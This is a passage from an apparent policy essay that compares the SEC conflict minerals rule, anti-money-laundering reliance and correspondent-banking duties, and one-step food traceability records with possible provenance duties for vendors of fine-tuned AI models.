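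Under the rule as written, companies that didn't know whether their metal had financed an armed group could describe a product as "DRC conflict undeterminable" for only the first two years, or four for smaller companies. After that, they would have had to state that the product had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'", the same words a company would use if it knew that its metal had financed an armed group.

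### The label the court struck down

The National Association of Manufacturers sued, and in April 2014 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected most of its case. But the court held that the rule violated the First Amendment by forcing companies to tell the SEC, and state on their websites, that their products had not been found conflict-free. The majority thought this phrase was more than a neutral fact about a product, because it made a company "confess blood on its hands".

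This partial victory matters to xAI's lawsuit against AB 2013, although the Ninth Circuit does not have to follow a court in Washington, D.C. The court removed a set phrase that carried a moral judgement, but the duties to inquire, describe the inquiry and publish the description all survived. A summary of training data looks more like the surviving duties, since developers write it themselves and it need not express an opinion. xAI's claim that its sources are trade secrets raises a separate question.

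After the ruling, the SEC's staff told companies that they did not have to use any of the labels, and that they needed an audit only if they chose to call a product "DRC conflict free". In April 2017, when the case ended, the staff added that they would not recommend enforcement against a company that skipped the due diligence part of the form. The law firm Skadden's client note *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026) confirms that this relief is still in effect. Companies must still make a good-faith effort to determine the minerals' country of origin, and they must briefly describe what they did and found. The staff's position does not bind the SEC's commissioners, who could still enforce the whole rule.

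The incentives are odd because a company can lawfully answer "unable to determine" without a label or an audit, but must pay an auditor before assuring customers that a product is conflict-free. GAO found that seven of the 1,017 companies that filed in 2023 submitted an audit, and 114 cited the SEC's guidance as their reason for not submitting one. None of the 100 filings that GAO examined closely called a product conflict-free.

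Most companies have nevertheless kept filing the longer report. The law firm Ropes & Gray attributes this to reluctance to change a routine that works and confusion about what the 2017 statement allows. One person in the industry told GAO that companies also fear losing business if they stop. The number of filers fell every year from 1,321 in 2014 to 1,005 in 2022, partly because of mergers. Some companies may also have stopped filing altogether. GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2023) reports a perception that the SEC is unlikely to punish anyone for not filing.

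### The questionnaire and the smelter

In practice, companies comply by sending their suppliers a questionnaire. An estimated 95% of those that filed in 2023 surveyed their suppliers, according to GAO, and 93% of those companies used the same form, the Conflict Minerals Reporting Template, which is maintained by an industry programme called the Responsible Minerals Initiative. The headphone company sends the form to its direct suppliers, which send it to theirs, until it reaches a firm that buys metal from a smelter and can name the smelter. Each firm then passes the names back to its customer. Because most companies use the same form, a component maker with hundreds of customers doesn't have to answer hundreds of different questionnaires.

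A company may have around 1,000 suppliers across many tiers. Of the companies that surveyed their suppliers in 2023, 42% reported that some had not replied. Among all filers, 43% reported incomplete or inaccurate answers, and 66% had trouble with complex supply chains or could not get information about specific products. Some suppliers list the smelters behind everything they sell, including those that had nothing to do with the customer's order. Some distributors refuse to answer because they don't manufacture anything. A company that hosts other people's models could make the same excuse.

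Simple arithmetic shows why so many careful companies end up unable to answer. To rule the region out, a company needs a correct answer from every supplier. If each of 100 suppliers gives one with a probability of 99%, the chance that they all do is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

If each of 1,000 suppliers independently had a 99% chance of giving a reliable answer, the chance that all of them would is about 0.00004, or 1 in 23,000. Real suppliers are not independent of one another, and some don't handle tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold, but a company can get reliable answers from almost every supplier and still not know where all its metals came from.

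The questionnaire asks for the names of smelters because only a limited number of smelters and refiners turn the ore into metal. One Congolese official estimated that the DRC alone has 4,000 to 5,000 mines for the four minerals, and there are far more products than mines. GAO calls the smelters and refiners a choke point, and auditing one covers both the mines that supply it and the products that use its metal. A smelter is also close to the last place where the ore's origin can be checked, since it mixes ore from many places and melts it.

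The Responsible Minerals Assurance Process, the largest audit programme, uses outside assessors to examine how plants manage their purchases and publishes a list of the plants that meet its standards. The headphone company compares this list with the names its suppliers sent. In 2023, 79% of filers used data from such a programme, and one company had dropped every plant that did not conform.

The audits have weaknesses that a buyer of AI models would recognise. Many of the companies that buy directly from smelters do not have to file with the SEC, so smelters may feel little pressure to take part, and some have withdrawn. Smelters also treat their sources as commercial secrets, so some audit programmes publish only a risk category for each plant's sources, or one combined list of countries for all the plants they audit. A company can therefore learn that its smelter passed without knowing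 which country its tin came from.

The smelters themselves rely on paperwork. GAO's *SEC Conflict Minerals Rule* (2016) warned that documents about the origin of ore were open to fraud, and that each stage of processing added to the risk. In the most common tracing method, workers bag ore from an inspected mine and attach a tag that should stay with the bag until export. GAO cites a 2022 investigation by the campaign group Global Witness, which reported that the most widely used scheme had tagged minerals from unapproved mines, including some occupied by armed groups. In December 2023 United Nations experts reported that due diligence had collapsed in one territory of the eastern province of North Kivu. Like a signature on a model file, a tag identifies the bag but does not prove that what somebody wrote about it is true.

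Congress gave the Department of Commerce the job of checking the auditors. In 2016, GAO found that the department had assessed none of the ten audits companies had filed, and that its officials acknowledged they lacked the expertise. GAO recommended that the department make a plan for assessing the audits. In February 2026, the department reported that it had taken no further action.

### What companies found out

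GAO estimates the results each year from a random sample of filings, which cover the metal that companies used in the previous year.

| | Filed in 2015 | Filed in 2022 | Filed in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached a preliminary answer about the country of origin | 49% | 51% | 63% |
| After due diligence, could not determine the source | 67% | 53% | 62% |
| After due diligence, did not determine whether armed groups had benefited | 97% | No figure | 85% |

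The last two rows cover only companies that did due diligence, which was 79% of filers in 2015 and 94% in 2023. The estimates have a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points, so the drop from 67% to 62% may not be real. The rise in preliminary answers probably is real, and it came from companies that learned their metal might have come from the DRC or its neighbours. Their share of filers went from 29% in 2015 to 47% in 2023, while the share that ruled the region out went from 19% to 15%. The inquiry therefore made some companies better informed, mostly because they learned they had a reason to look further.

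Further checks seldom settled where a company's metal came from. In 2023, a third of the companies that did due diligence concluded that their metal may have come from the region, and none concluded that it had not. The 15% that reached a conclusion about armed groups all reported that their metal had not benefited any. That may be true, but a company that discovered a payment to a militia would have a strong reason to change supplier or word its conclusion vaguely. The lack of any report of such a payment is therefore weak evidence that none was made.

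The rule seems to have changed companies' practices more than it improved their answers about where their minerals came from. Manufacturers added sourcing terms to their policies, and some warned suppliers that they might stop buying from them, though people in the industry told GAO that replacing a supplier several tiers away is slow. Forty-two companies reported in 2023 on cobalt, which the rule does not cover. One organisation that helps trace minerals in the DRC, Rwanda and Burundi recorded 1,613 alleged incidents in one year and classed 159 as highly serious. Much of this evidence comes from 13 interviews with people in the industry, some of whom GAO found through a trade conference, and they could be expected to view their own work favourably.

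### Whether it reduced violence

Congress cared about what happened in the DRC, and the results there are much worse. GAO tested the law's effect using monthly records of battles, explosions and attacks on civilians in 90 territories and cities of the eastern DRC from July 2004 to December 2022. The records come from ACLED, which collects data on conflicts. GAO compared territories the law was likely to affect strongly with those it was likely to affect less. The first group included three provinces where the Congolese president banned mining from September 2010 to March 2011, and any other territory with a mine on the US State Department's map of conflict areas.

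In simplified form, the main regression was

V(i,t) = a(i) + b(t) + β·P(i,t) + γ·P(i,t)·G(i) + θ·P(i,t)·T(i) + other controls

V is 1 if any violence occurred in territory *i* during month *t*, and 0 otherwise. P is 1 in strongly affected territories after July 2010, when the Dodd-Frank Act became law. G is the number of small-scale gold mines in the territory, and T is the number of tantalum, tin and tungsten mines. The term a(i) accounts for fixed features of a territory, such as its geography, and b(t) accounts for anything that affects every territory in the same month, such as a national election. The other controls include rainfall, metal prices and violence nearby. GAO preferred recording whether violence occurred to counting incidents, because a count would rise if observers simply started reporting more of them.

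GAO found no evidence that violence had fallen. Each additional gold mine was associated with a 0.1 to 0.2 percentage point increase in the chance of violence in a given month. In the average strongly affected territory with gold mines, violence was 43% to 95% more likely than before the law. When GAO split the territories into four groups by their number of gold mines, nearly all the increase was in the group with the most mines. It found no such increase around mines for the other three metals.

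GAO compared each neighbouring country with a synthetic control, a weighted blend of other poor countries that matched it before the law. GAO used the blend's later history to estimate what would have happened without the law. In eight neighbours, violence up to August 2015 changed about as much as it did in other poor countries.

Gold is easy to carry, hard to trace after melting, and mostly goes to jewellery markets in the Middle East and Asia that the SEC does not regulate. Researchers have suggested that armed groups gave up on the metals that buyers were tracing and fought over gold instead. A 2023 survey found interference by armed groups, soldiers or criminals at 55% of small gold sites and 35% of the others. Armed groups also had other income. M23, for example, took an average of $27,000 a month by taxing people who carried goods through a single border crossing.

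The SEC objected strongly to the analysis in comments that GAO printed with its report. It pointed out that the statute dates from July 2010, but companies did not have to disclose anything until June 2014. Section 1502 applied throughout the eastern DRC, including the comparison territories. Other events also hit the affected territories harder than the rest, such as the president's mining ban, a boycott by electronics companies from April 2011, and M23's rebellion of 2012 and 2013. Violence might have been even worse without the law.

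GAO replied that companies and governments had begun to act as soon as the law passed, and that its results held when it ended the data at 2016 or left out a source that had increased its reporting. Those checks do not address the criticism about the mining ban, because GAO used the banned provinces to decide which territories counted as strongly affected. Its regression cannot separate the effects of the ban from those of the American law, and whether the law caused the ban is a matter of judgement. The finding that violence did not fall is therefore better supported than the claim that the rule spread it.

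GAO also summarises several peer-reviewed studies. Parker and Vadheim (2017) found more looting and violence against civilians in the first years after the law. Stoop and colleagues (2018) found more battles, looting and attacks in territories with an average number of gold mines. Bloem (2023) estimated that the chance of conflict roughly doubled in the period up to 2016, and that the number of workers at tantalum, tin and tungsten mines fell by 42% to 51%. Bloem suggests that miners who lost their income became easier for armed groups to recruit.

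Baik and colleagues (2024) measured changes from 2014, when companies began to file. They found that conflict became less likely in territories with an average number of tantalum, tin and tungsten mines, and more likely in those with an average number of gold mines. The SEC complained that GAO had left out another of the study's results, a fall of about 35% in the average number of conflicts in mining regions relative to other regions. The choice of date may explain part of the disagreement, because buyers mostly avoided Congolese metal in 2010 and 2011, but by 2014 some could buy it through tracing schemes. A 2020 study of those schemes found that nearby households reported less interference from undisciplined soldiers and saw more state mining officials, but did not feel safer.

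### The campaign to repeal it

In a 2025 speech quoted by Ropes & Gray, SEC commissioner Mark Uyeda cited GAO's findings and argued that "social change through financial disclosure regulation does not usually work". Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, introduced a repeal bill on 15 January 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 7085* (2026) would delete both Section 1502 and the disclosure duty it created. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, backed the bill in *Support for HFSC Markup* (2026). The House Financial Services Committee approved it by 30 votes to 24 on 22 January and sent it to the full House on 19 March. As of mid-June, the bill tracker wtfvote.us listed no later action on its page *H.R. 7085* (2026).

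Huizenga and the committee's chairman, French Hill, then tried a quicker way. In a letter of 2 June from the House Committee on Financial Services (2026), they asked President Trump to end the requirements himself, or at least revise or waive them. They cited a 2015 estimate that compliance had cost $709 million and taken six million hours of staff time. That averages more than half a million dollars and about 4,500 hours for each of the roughly 1,300 companies filing then. They also quoted a Rwandan minister who told Congress that the rule had created an "Africa-free" market instead of a conflict-free one, and they argued that Chinese companies had gained because American companies were absent.

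The complaint about cost is fair, because many companies paid to comply and then reported that they could not tell where their minerals came from. But the letter does not mention GAO's finding that the rule had improved the tracing of minerals.

Ropes & Gray explains that the president can end the disclosure requirements only by certifying that no armed group is still directly involved in the minerals trade and benefiting from it. A waiver of up to two years requires only a finding that it serves national security. The letter relies on the Washington Accords, the 2025 peace agreement between the DRC and Rwanda. A year after the accords, the United States has imposed sanctions on Rwanda's defence ministry, according to Diarra (2026), in *Congo Minerals Flow as US Presses Rwanda*. The sanctions make it hard to certify that the armed groups are out of the trade, so a waiver looks easier.

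### Where models differ from metal

The vendor in the clinic's chain could send the team a short questionnaire asking which model it started from, what that model's licence forbids, where the medical data came from and who checked it. The team could answer from memory. But a team that gives its model away lacks a metal supplier's incentive to fill in the form, which is to keep a customer. Company representatives told GAO that even among manufacturers, the largest firms are the ones with enough purchasing power to make suppliers cooperate.

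A smelter can also sell each tonne of tin only once, so an auditor can ask why it sold more than its documented purchases would yield. Anyone can copy a file of weights without limit, so there is no quantity to reconcile and no shipment to tag. But every copy of a model has the same history, so the team could answer the questions once on its hub page for every future user, whereas a smelter's sources change with each delivery.

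Although no stage in a model's life physically resembles smelting, training a base model comes closest because it blends the documents so thoroughly that nobody can separate them again. But someone with a rented computer can then fine-tune the model or merge it with another, and each change may add material that an audit of the base developer would not have covered. Model hubs or large base developers might take on some of the smelter's role, though nothing obliges them to now.

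A model's parent is easier to identify than the mine a metal came from. Refined metal offers few clues to its origin, although a Swiss refiner and the University of Lausanne have developed a way to compare gold with samples from the mine it supposedly came from. A vendor can compare a fine-tuned model with its suspected parent in minutes. If lawmakers wrote a Section 1502 for models, they could refuse to accept "unable to determine" as an answer about a downloaded model's parent unless the company had run such a comparison. For training data, that answer would often be honest, but a vendor that gave it should at least have to show whom it asked.

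A rule based on comparing models' weights might also have a gap, as conflict minerals rules do for gold. A developer who wanted to hide a model's ancestry could distil the parent model instead of fine-tuning it, and the comparison would miss the link.

The failure to reduce violence is a weaker argument against a similar duty for AI vendors than the failure to get answers from suppliers. A headphone company's findings could help the Congolese only if the company changed its purchases, the change cost an armed group money, and the group then fought less. An AI vendor can act on its findings more directly. If it learns that its assistant's dosage figures came from a web forum, it can have a pharmacist correct them or take the assistant off the market.

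The job losses at the mines are a more worrying precedent. Buyers found it easier to avoid the DRC than to find out which of its mines were conflict-free. A vendor with a duty to ask what went into its models might likewise buy only from a few large companies with compliance departments. A small team that had recorded every source in its medical data would then lose its users, just as a team that had copied its data from a forum would.

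## Anti-money-laundering checks and the duty on the firm in the middle

Money laundering means disguising the proceeds of crime as lawful income. Governments have made banks do much of the work of finding criminal money because most money passes through a bank, as most tin passes through a smelter. The law requires banks to check their customers, whereas a smelter can decline an audit. The launderer knows where the money came from, but the bank sees a name, some documents and a series of payments.

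The American rules began with the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which made banks keep records of their customers and report cash transactions above $10,000. *Anti-Money Laundering* (Judge and Kashyap, 2024) traces the act's history. Congress has never raised the $10,000 threshold, although that sum in 1970 would be worth more than $80,000 today. Congress made money laundering a crime in 1986, and after the attacks of 11 September 2001 it made banks look into their customers' affairs, which they had long resisted.

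Most countries now have similar laws, largely because of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 governments set up in 1989 to write common standards. FATF cannot force countries to adopt its standards, but it publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and a listed country can lose foreign investment and access to foreign banks.

### The bank's duties towards its own customer

When an import company wants to open an account, the bank must confirm the company's identity from reliable documents and ask what the account is for. It must also identify the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the company, including through nominees or holding companies. American rules cover anyone who owns at least 25% of the shares, directly or through other companies, plus one person who runs the business. If a woman owns 60% of a holding company that owns half of the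 importer, her share is 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%, and the bank must identify her. If the holding company owned only 40% of the importer, her share would be 24%, below the ownership threshold. Five partners who each owned a fifth would also fall below it.

The bank must check the identity of each person the company names as an owner. It may rely on the company's statement that these people are the owners, unless it knows something that casts doubt on that statement.

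The bank then grades the customer's risk. An importer that handles a lot of cash, or trades with a country known for weak controls, should get more questions and closer attention than a salaried teacher. Once the account is open, software checks payments against rules, such as one that flags a series of cash deposits just under $10,000. When a payment matches a rule, the software raises an alert and an analyst decides whether to investigate.

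An American bank must report a transaction above a modest value if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the money is criminal, so constructive knowledge is enough. The report goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, and the bank may not tell the customer about it. The bank must also keep its records for five years so that investigators can reconstruct what happened.

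The law requires a bank to run an anti-money-laundering programme suited to its business, with written controls, an officer in charge, trained staff, independent testing and continuing checks on customers. A bank with a poor programme can break the law even if no launderer ever uses it, while failing to catch a launderer isn't necessarily a violation if the programme is sound.

### When the customer is another bank

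A furniture shop in a small country wants to pay an American supplier in dollars. The shop's bank has no American branch, but it has an account with a bank in New York, which makes the payment on its behalf. In this arrangement, called correspondent banking, the New York bank is the correspondent and the shop's bank is the respondent. The correspondent has never dealt with the shop and knows little more about it than what the payment message contains.

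FATF's Recommendation 13 sets out what the correspondent must do before it opens such an account. It must learn enough about the respondent to understand its business. It must use public information to judge the respondent's reputation, how well its country supervises it, and whether anyone has investigated it for money laundering. It must also assess the respondent's controls, get approval from its own senior managers, and make clear which bank is responsible for what.

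The correspondent doesn't have to investigate the shop. A bank must know the facts about its own customer, but for its customer's customers it only has to know how well someone else checks them. This is a practical answer to the accountability horizon that Cobbe and colleagues described, because a bank can find out how well those checks are done even when it cannot see the parties being checked.

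The rule is stricter when the shop can use the New York account directly, for instance by writing cheques on it. FATF calls this a payable-through account. The correspondent must then be satisfied that the respondent has checked every customer with this access and can hand over the results on request. FATF also forbids dealings with shell banks, which have no physical presence in any country and aren't part of a supervised group. The correspondent must also be satisfied that its respondents don't let shell banks use their accounts.

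The respondent may itself hold accounts for several smaller banks, and the New York bank would then move money for the customers of banks it has no relationship with. It can ask the respondent about these nested accounts, but it depends on the respondent to answer fully, as a headphone company depends on its suppliers to name the smelter.

### Relying on another firm's checks

When a stockbroker introduces a client to an investment fund, the fund may want to rely on the broker's checks so that the client doesn't have to produce the same passport and company documents twice. FATF's *Recommendation 17* lets countries allow this under conditions. The fund must immediately obtain the broker's findings on who the client is, who owns it and what it wants. It must also be confident that the broker will supply copies of the documents without delay and is supervised for this kind of work. The broker's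 country also matters, though authorities can relax this condition for firms in the same well-supervised financial group.

The fund remains responsible for the checks. If the broker accepted a forged passport, the fund's regulator can act against the fund, which may then try to recover its loss from the broker. The fund can rely on the broker to identify the client at the start, but the fund itself must monitor what the client does afterwards.

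Recommendation 17 does not apply to outsourcing. A contractor that checks documents on the fund's instructions and by the fund's procedures is doing the fund's own work. The broker, by contrast, has its own relationship with the client and its own legal duty to get the answers right, which is the main reason to trust those answers.

### TD Bank and the payments nobody checked

A bank could easily evade these duties if it could escape liability by avoiding the facts. In civil cases under the Bank Secrecy Act, the government can therefore prove that a bank acted wilfully by showing reckless disregard or wilful blindness, without showing that the bank knew it was breaking the law.

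TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiring to launder money, to file inaccurate cash reports and to run an inadequate anti-money-laundering programme. The bank admitted, in the statement of facts attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2024), that senior executives had known of serious gaps in its controls. It made no substantive update to its monitoring software between 2014 and 2022. From January 2018 to April 2024 the software covered about 8% of the bank's transaction volume. The remainder, about $18.3 trillion, included most cheques and all domestic transfers through the automated clearing house, the network that handles routine payments such as wages and bills. Executives expected every department to keep its budget flat, including the one that looked for money laundering.

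Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank. The organiser of the largest scheme brought in cash, sometimes more than a million dollars in a day, and paid it into accounts in other people's names. He gave bank employees gift cards worth more than $57,000. The bank left his name off more than 500 cash reports, although it knew he had made the deposits. Another network posed as jewellery wholesalers and used at least five shell companies with the same signatories. The bank could see the shared signatories from the day the accounts were opened, but it filed a report only after law enforcement alerted it, when the network had already moved nearly $120 million. In the third scheme, five bank employees opened accounts and supplied cash cards for launderers who sent about $39 million to Colombia.

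The admitted facts go beyond wilful blindness, since some employees took bribes and knew whom they were helping. The executives' conduct is closer to wilful blindness. They may never have heard of the jewellery wholesalers, but they knew which kinds of payment nobody was checking and left them unchecked because checking cost money. According to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024), the bank also told branches to stop filing internal reports on certain suspicious customers.

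TD Bank agreed to pay the Justice Department $1.89 billion, consisting of a $1.43 billion fine and a $452 million forfeiture. FinCEN imposed a record $1.3 billion penalty and accused the bank of failing to report about $1.5 billion in suspicious transactions. The authorities credited some of the penalties against others, bringing the total to roughly $3 billion, and the bank admits only the facts in the plea agreement (ABA Banking Journal, 2024). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, also restricted the bank's growth, making it harder for the bank to treat the fines as a cost of doing business (OCC, 2024).

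### How much criminal money the checks catch

Authorities seize an estimated 0.1% to 1.1% of criminal money. Judge and Kashyap trace the widely quoted 0.2% to a 2011 United Nations report, and the 1.1% to a 2016 report by Europol, the EU's police agency. The 0.1% estimate comes from Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020), which argues that compliance costs more than a hundred times what the authorities recover. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes the sums behind this claim, which are about $3 billion recovered out of $3 trillion in annual criminal income, at a cost of more than $300 billion.

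Pol warns that the data are "poorly validated" and that the findings "cannot be definitive". The ratio of costs to recoveries depends heavily on the estimates used. If authorities recovered 1.1% of $3 trillion, or $33 billion, a cost of $300 billion would be about nine times the recoveries. The regime may still be a bad bargain at that ratio, but other benefits could more easily make up the difference.

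The cost figures are also uncertain. Estimates of $200–400 billion a year come from consultancy surveys. LexisNexis, whose survey put the worldwide cost at $274 billion in 2022, sells compliance services and has no reason to understate the burden. Judge and Kashyap add that firms often run these checks as part of a wider compliance department, so the firms themselves may not know what the checks cost.

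The share of money seized is a poor measure of success. If the checks frightened criminals away from banks, the authorities would seize very little. A useless system might still produce large seizures if there were enough criminal money to find. Pol's better point is that governments never set a measurable target for reducing crime, so nobody can judge the regime against one.

Investigators do use the reports banks send them. Judge and Kashyap cite a GAO survey of staff at six federal agencies, in which 72% of respondents had used bank reports in existing investigations. Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) found that, over three years, the main subject appeared in such a report in more than 83% of the cases they recommended for prosecution. But a match does not show that the report started the case or helped to solve it. Many people appear in a report somewhere, because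 banks report every cash transaction above $10,000, and banks and other businesses together filed 3.6 million suspicious activity reports in 2022, up from 280,000 in 2002.

Part of the increase in reports comes from rules that made more firms outside banking file them, but banks also file far more than they used to. Banks may be detecting more suspicious activity, or they may be reporting anything doubtful to protect themselves. Judge and Kashyap cannot tell which from the public data. Defensive reporting would be a sensible response to the rules, because a bank that reports too little risks a penalty, while a needless report only takes up staff time.

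### Measuring the effect of stricter standards

Rich countries tend to have both strict standards and less crime, so a simple comparison between countries cannot show whether the standards work. In *No Country for Dirty Money?*, Fracassi, Lee and Roukny present what they call the first comprehensive causal analysis. They use the fact that FATF evaluates each country about once every ten years, on a schedule set in advance. Countries improve mostly while FATF is scrutinizing them. On a scale from 1 to 4, average compliance scores rose by 0.34 to 0.44 points in the three years after an evaluation began and by 0.07 in the seven years before the next one.

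The order of evaluation depends mainly on the order in the previous round, although a poor earlier score moves a country forward slightly. Its trade and wealth don't predict its place. The timing therefore works roughly like an outside push towards stricter rules. The researchers matched each evaluated country with five others that were similar in income, population and earlier compliance but had no evaluation around that time. They compared the two groups from two years before the evaluation to four years after it. In simplified form, the regression for trade was

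log *y*(i,j,t) = β·E(i,j,t) + a(i,j) + b(t)

Here *y* is trade from country *i* to country *j* in year *t*, and E is 1 if one of the two countries has already had its evaluation and 0 otherwise. The term a(i,j) accounts for lasting features of the pair, such as distance, and b(t) accounts for changes that affect the whole matched group in a given year. The coefficient β is the estimated effect.

| Outcome in the four years after an evaluation | Estimated effect |
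|---|---|
| Cross-border trade | Down 3.7% |
| Foreign direct investment | Up 8.1% |
| Detected money laundering cases | Up 31.4% |
| Corruption, bribery and fraud cases | No measurable change |
| Drug prices, overdoses and treatment | No measurable change |
| Human trafficking cases and victims | No measurable change |

The summary on a co-author's website, apparently of a later version, gives a 37% rise in detected cases. Fracassi and colleagues also report there that trade fell mainly in goods that launderers favour. This makes the loss of trade harder to interpret. Launderers move money abroad by inflating invoices, which count as trade, so part of the fall may be fraud that stopped.

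The rise in detected cases is evidence that the standards change something, but Fracassi and colleagues cannot tell whether banks noticed more laundering or police brought more charges because assessors were visiting. They also note that the lack of an effect on other crimes doesn't prove the standards failed, because better controls may deter some crimes while exposing others, crime statistics are poor, and four years may be too short. Criminals may also have moved to countries with weaker rules. The study measures what happens when a country tightens an existing regime, so it cannot show what would happen without one.

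Sproat (2023) concludes in *Is the UK’s anti-money laundering regime “worth the candle”?* that the regime costs billions of pounds and has not significantly reduced drug trafficking or organised criminals' income. The evidence as a whole suggests that the checks leave records that investigators use and bring more laundering to light, but nobody has shown that they reduce the crimes that produce the money.

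### De-risking

The checks have a clearer effect on some lawful customers, who lose their accounts. Suppose the New York bank earns $20,000 a year from the furniture shop's bank, and proper checks on that bank cost $30,000. Closing the account is then the cheapest way to comply, however honest the small bank is. Dropping whole classes of customer in this way, such as money-transfer firms or banks from a particular region, is called de-risking. FATF (2016) observed that banks were increasingly avoiding risks instead of managing them in the relationships that connect poorer countries to international payments.

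Banks de-risk because the rules punish them for serving bad customers but not for refusing good ones. Electronics companies behaved similarly when they stopped buying Congolese metal. De-risking doesn't necessarily cut criminals off from money services, because they can use less supervised firms. Judge and Kashyap report that American supervision of money-transfer businesses is much weaker than that of banks.

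The cost of checking also favours large firms. Fracassi and colleagues review one study that found strict enforcement in the United States moved lending from smaller banks to larger ones. Another study they review found that when Colombia tightened enforcement, criminals deposited less and banks then lent less to unrelated businesses. Judge and Kashyap describe a three-way conflict between catching launderers, protecting privacy and keeping ordinary people in the banking system, but they think the present rules could improve a good deal before that conflict becomes unavoidable.

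### The American changes of 2026

The Treasury now argues that supervisors have paid too much attention to paperwork. Under a rule FinCEN (2026) proposed in April, supervisors would judge a bank's programme by its effectiveness, and banks could put more effort into risky customers and less into safe ones. FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026) explains that the rule would separate a programme's design from its daily operation. If a bank had designed its programme properly, FinCEN would generally act only against a "significant or systemic failure" to carry it out. Other supervisors would have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice before taking serious action against a bank. The Federal Reserve published a separate proposal in July for the banks it supervises.

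TD Bank would probably have been liable under these rules too, because a properly designed programme must keep up with a bank's risks, and TD Bank's did not change for years. The proposal would matter more for smaller lapses. It could reduce defensive reporting and de-risking if banks believed that an honest mistake over one customer would not bring a penalty. But supervisors would have to recognise an effective programme, which researchers have struggled to do for whole countries. One of FinCEN's tests would be whether a bank gives law enforcement highly useful information, but this is hard for outsiders to verify because the law restricts disclosure of how investigators use the reports.

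FinCEN has also eased the checks on ownership. Since February 2026, banks no longer have to identify and verify a company's owners every time it opens another account, which seems a sensible way to avoid repetition. In 2025 FinCEN had already exempted American companies from reporting their owners to a new national register, which Congress created partly because shell companies make it easy to hide. That exemption leaves banks with less information to check a customer's answers against.

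### The vendor and the fine-tuner's word

The clinic's vendor is in much the same position as the investment fund. The team that made the fine-tune knows where the dosage figures came from, and the vendor would like to rely on what the team tells it. Judged by the conditions in Recommendation 17, the vendor has little basis for doing so.

| Condition | The fund relying on a broker | The vendor relying on the team |
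|---|---|---|
| Get the findings at once | The broker hands over the client's identity, owners and purpose | The hub page names the base model but not the medical data |
| Be able to get the documents | The broker agrees to supply copies | The team has agreed to nothing |
| The other firm is under supervision | A financial regulator oversees the broker | Nobody oversees the team |
| Keep final responsibility | The regulator can act against the fund | The AI Act's high-risk rules may do this, from December 2027 at the earliest |

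By these standards, the vendor would have to check the dosages itself. A rule modelled on Recommendation 13 would require less. The vendor would have to find out how the team collects and checks its data, as a correspondent bank assesses a respondent bank's controls, but would not have to trace all 40,000 questions. If the team could not describe any checks, the vendor would have reason to doubt the data.

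The TD Bank case also suggests how a regulator could treat a vendor that avoided the question. If the vendor's managers knew that no one had ever tested the assistant's advice about medicines, and left it untested to save money, they would have made much the same choice as the bank's executives, even if nobody at the vendor knew that a particular dosage was wrong.

The parallel with banks weakens after the first conversation. A bank can question a customer again whenever a payment looks odd, and the customer has a reason to answer because the bank can close the account. The vendor has no such hold over a team that gives its model away, and many uploaders on a hub use a pseudonym and never reply. The uploader may have deleted the data, or the account, long before anyone notices a fault. A vendor could refuse models from people it cannot identify, as a bank can refuse customers who won't give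 a name, but careful small publishers would again lose out. Often only the hub has any way to reach a pseudonymous uploader, and that may be just an email address.

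## Food traceability and the one-step record

Food law requires a company to be able to name the firms that supplied it and the firms it supplied, but the company need not know about the rest of the chain. If people fall ill, the authorities collect each firm's records in turn and work out the food's route themselves. Each firm therefore has a lighter duty than a correspondent bank, which has to judge how well another bank checks its customers.

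In the EU, this duty comes from Article 18 of the General Food Law of 2002, which has applied since January 2005. Every food business must be able to identify its suppliers and its business customers, and must give this information to the authorities on demand. The American duty comes from the Bioterrorism Act of 2002. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates most American food apart from meat and poultry, wrote the rules. Firms must record the name, address and phone number of each source, recipient and transporter, along with the date, the quantity and a description of the food. The FDA can demand these records within 24 hours if it reasonably believes that a food is a serious threat to health. Farms and restaurants are exempt.

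### How investigators rebuild a chain

*The Food and Drug Administration's Food Traceability Rule* (Congressional Research Service, 2026), a briefing for Congress, explains the method with a simulated outbreak. The patients ate at two restaurants or bought food at a grocery store, and 15 firms supplied those three outlets directly or indirectly. One restaurant bought from two distributors. The first distributor's records lead to a company that grows and packs its own produce. The second distributor bought from a repacker, which bought from a packer, which bought from a different grower. Investigators trace the other two outlets' suppliers in the same way and find that only the first grower supplied all three.

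No one in that chain could have named the grower who supplied each outlet, but no one was required to, which neatly avoids the accountability horizon.

One-step records can fail to trace food within a firm. A distributor that buys tomatoes from ten growers can truthfully list all ten without knowing which of them grew the tomatoes in a particular box. The European Commission's guidance on Article 18 encourages firms to record which incoming batches went into which outgoing ones, but does not require it.

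### Forty products from the shops

For *Traceability in the Food Supply Chain* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2009), the US health department's watchdog tested the American system. Its staff bought 40 items in and around New York, Chicago, San Francisco and Washington, four each of ten everyday foods such as eggs, flour, tomatoes and bottled water. They asked each shop who had supplied the item, then asked that supplier the same question, and so on towards the farm. They contacted 220 firms and farms in all.

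They traced five of the 40 items through every stage. For another 31, they could name only the firms that had probably handled the item. For the last four, at least one firm gave no information about its possible sources. The five successes make the system look better than it is, because three were cartons of eggs that had gone straight from a farm to a shop. Of the other 37 items, they fully traced only a yogurt and a bottle of water.

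Mixing food from different farms caused some of the worst traceability failures. A storage firm did not know which farms' wheat had gone into one bag of flour, so it listed every farm that had delivered wheat in the previous harvest season. A grain store manager estimated that contaminated grain from a single farm could put millions of bags at risk.

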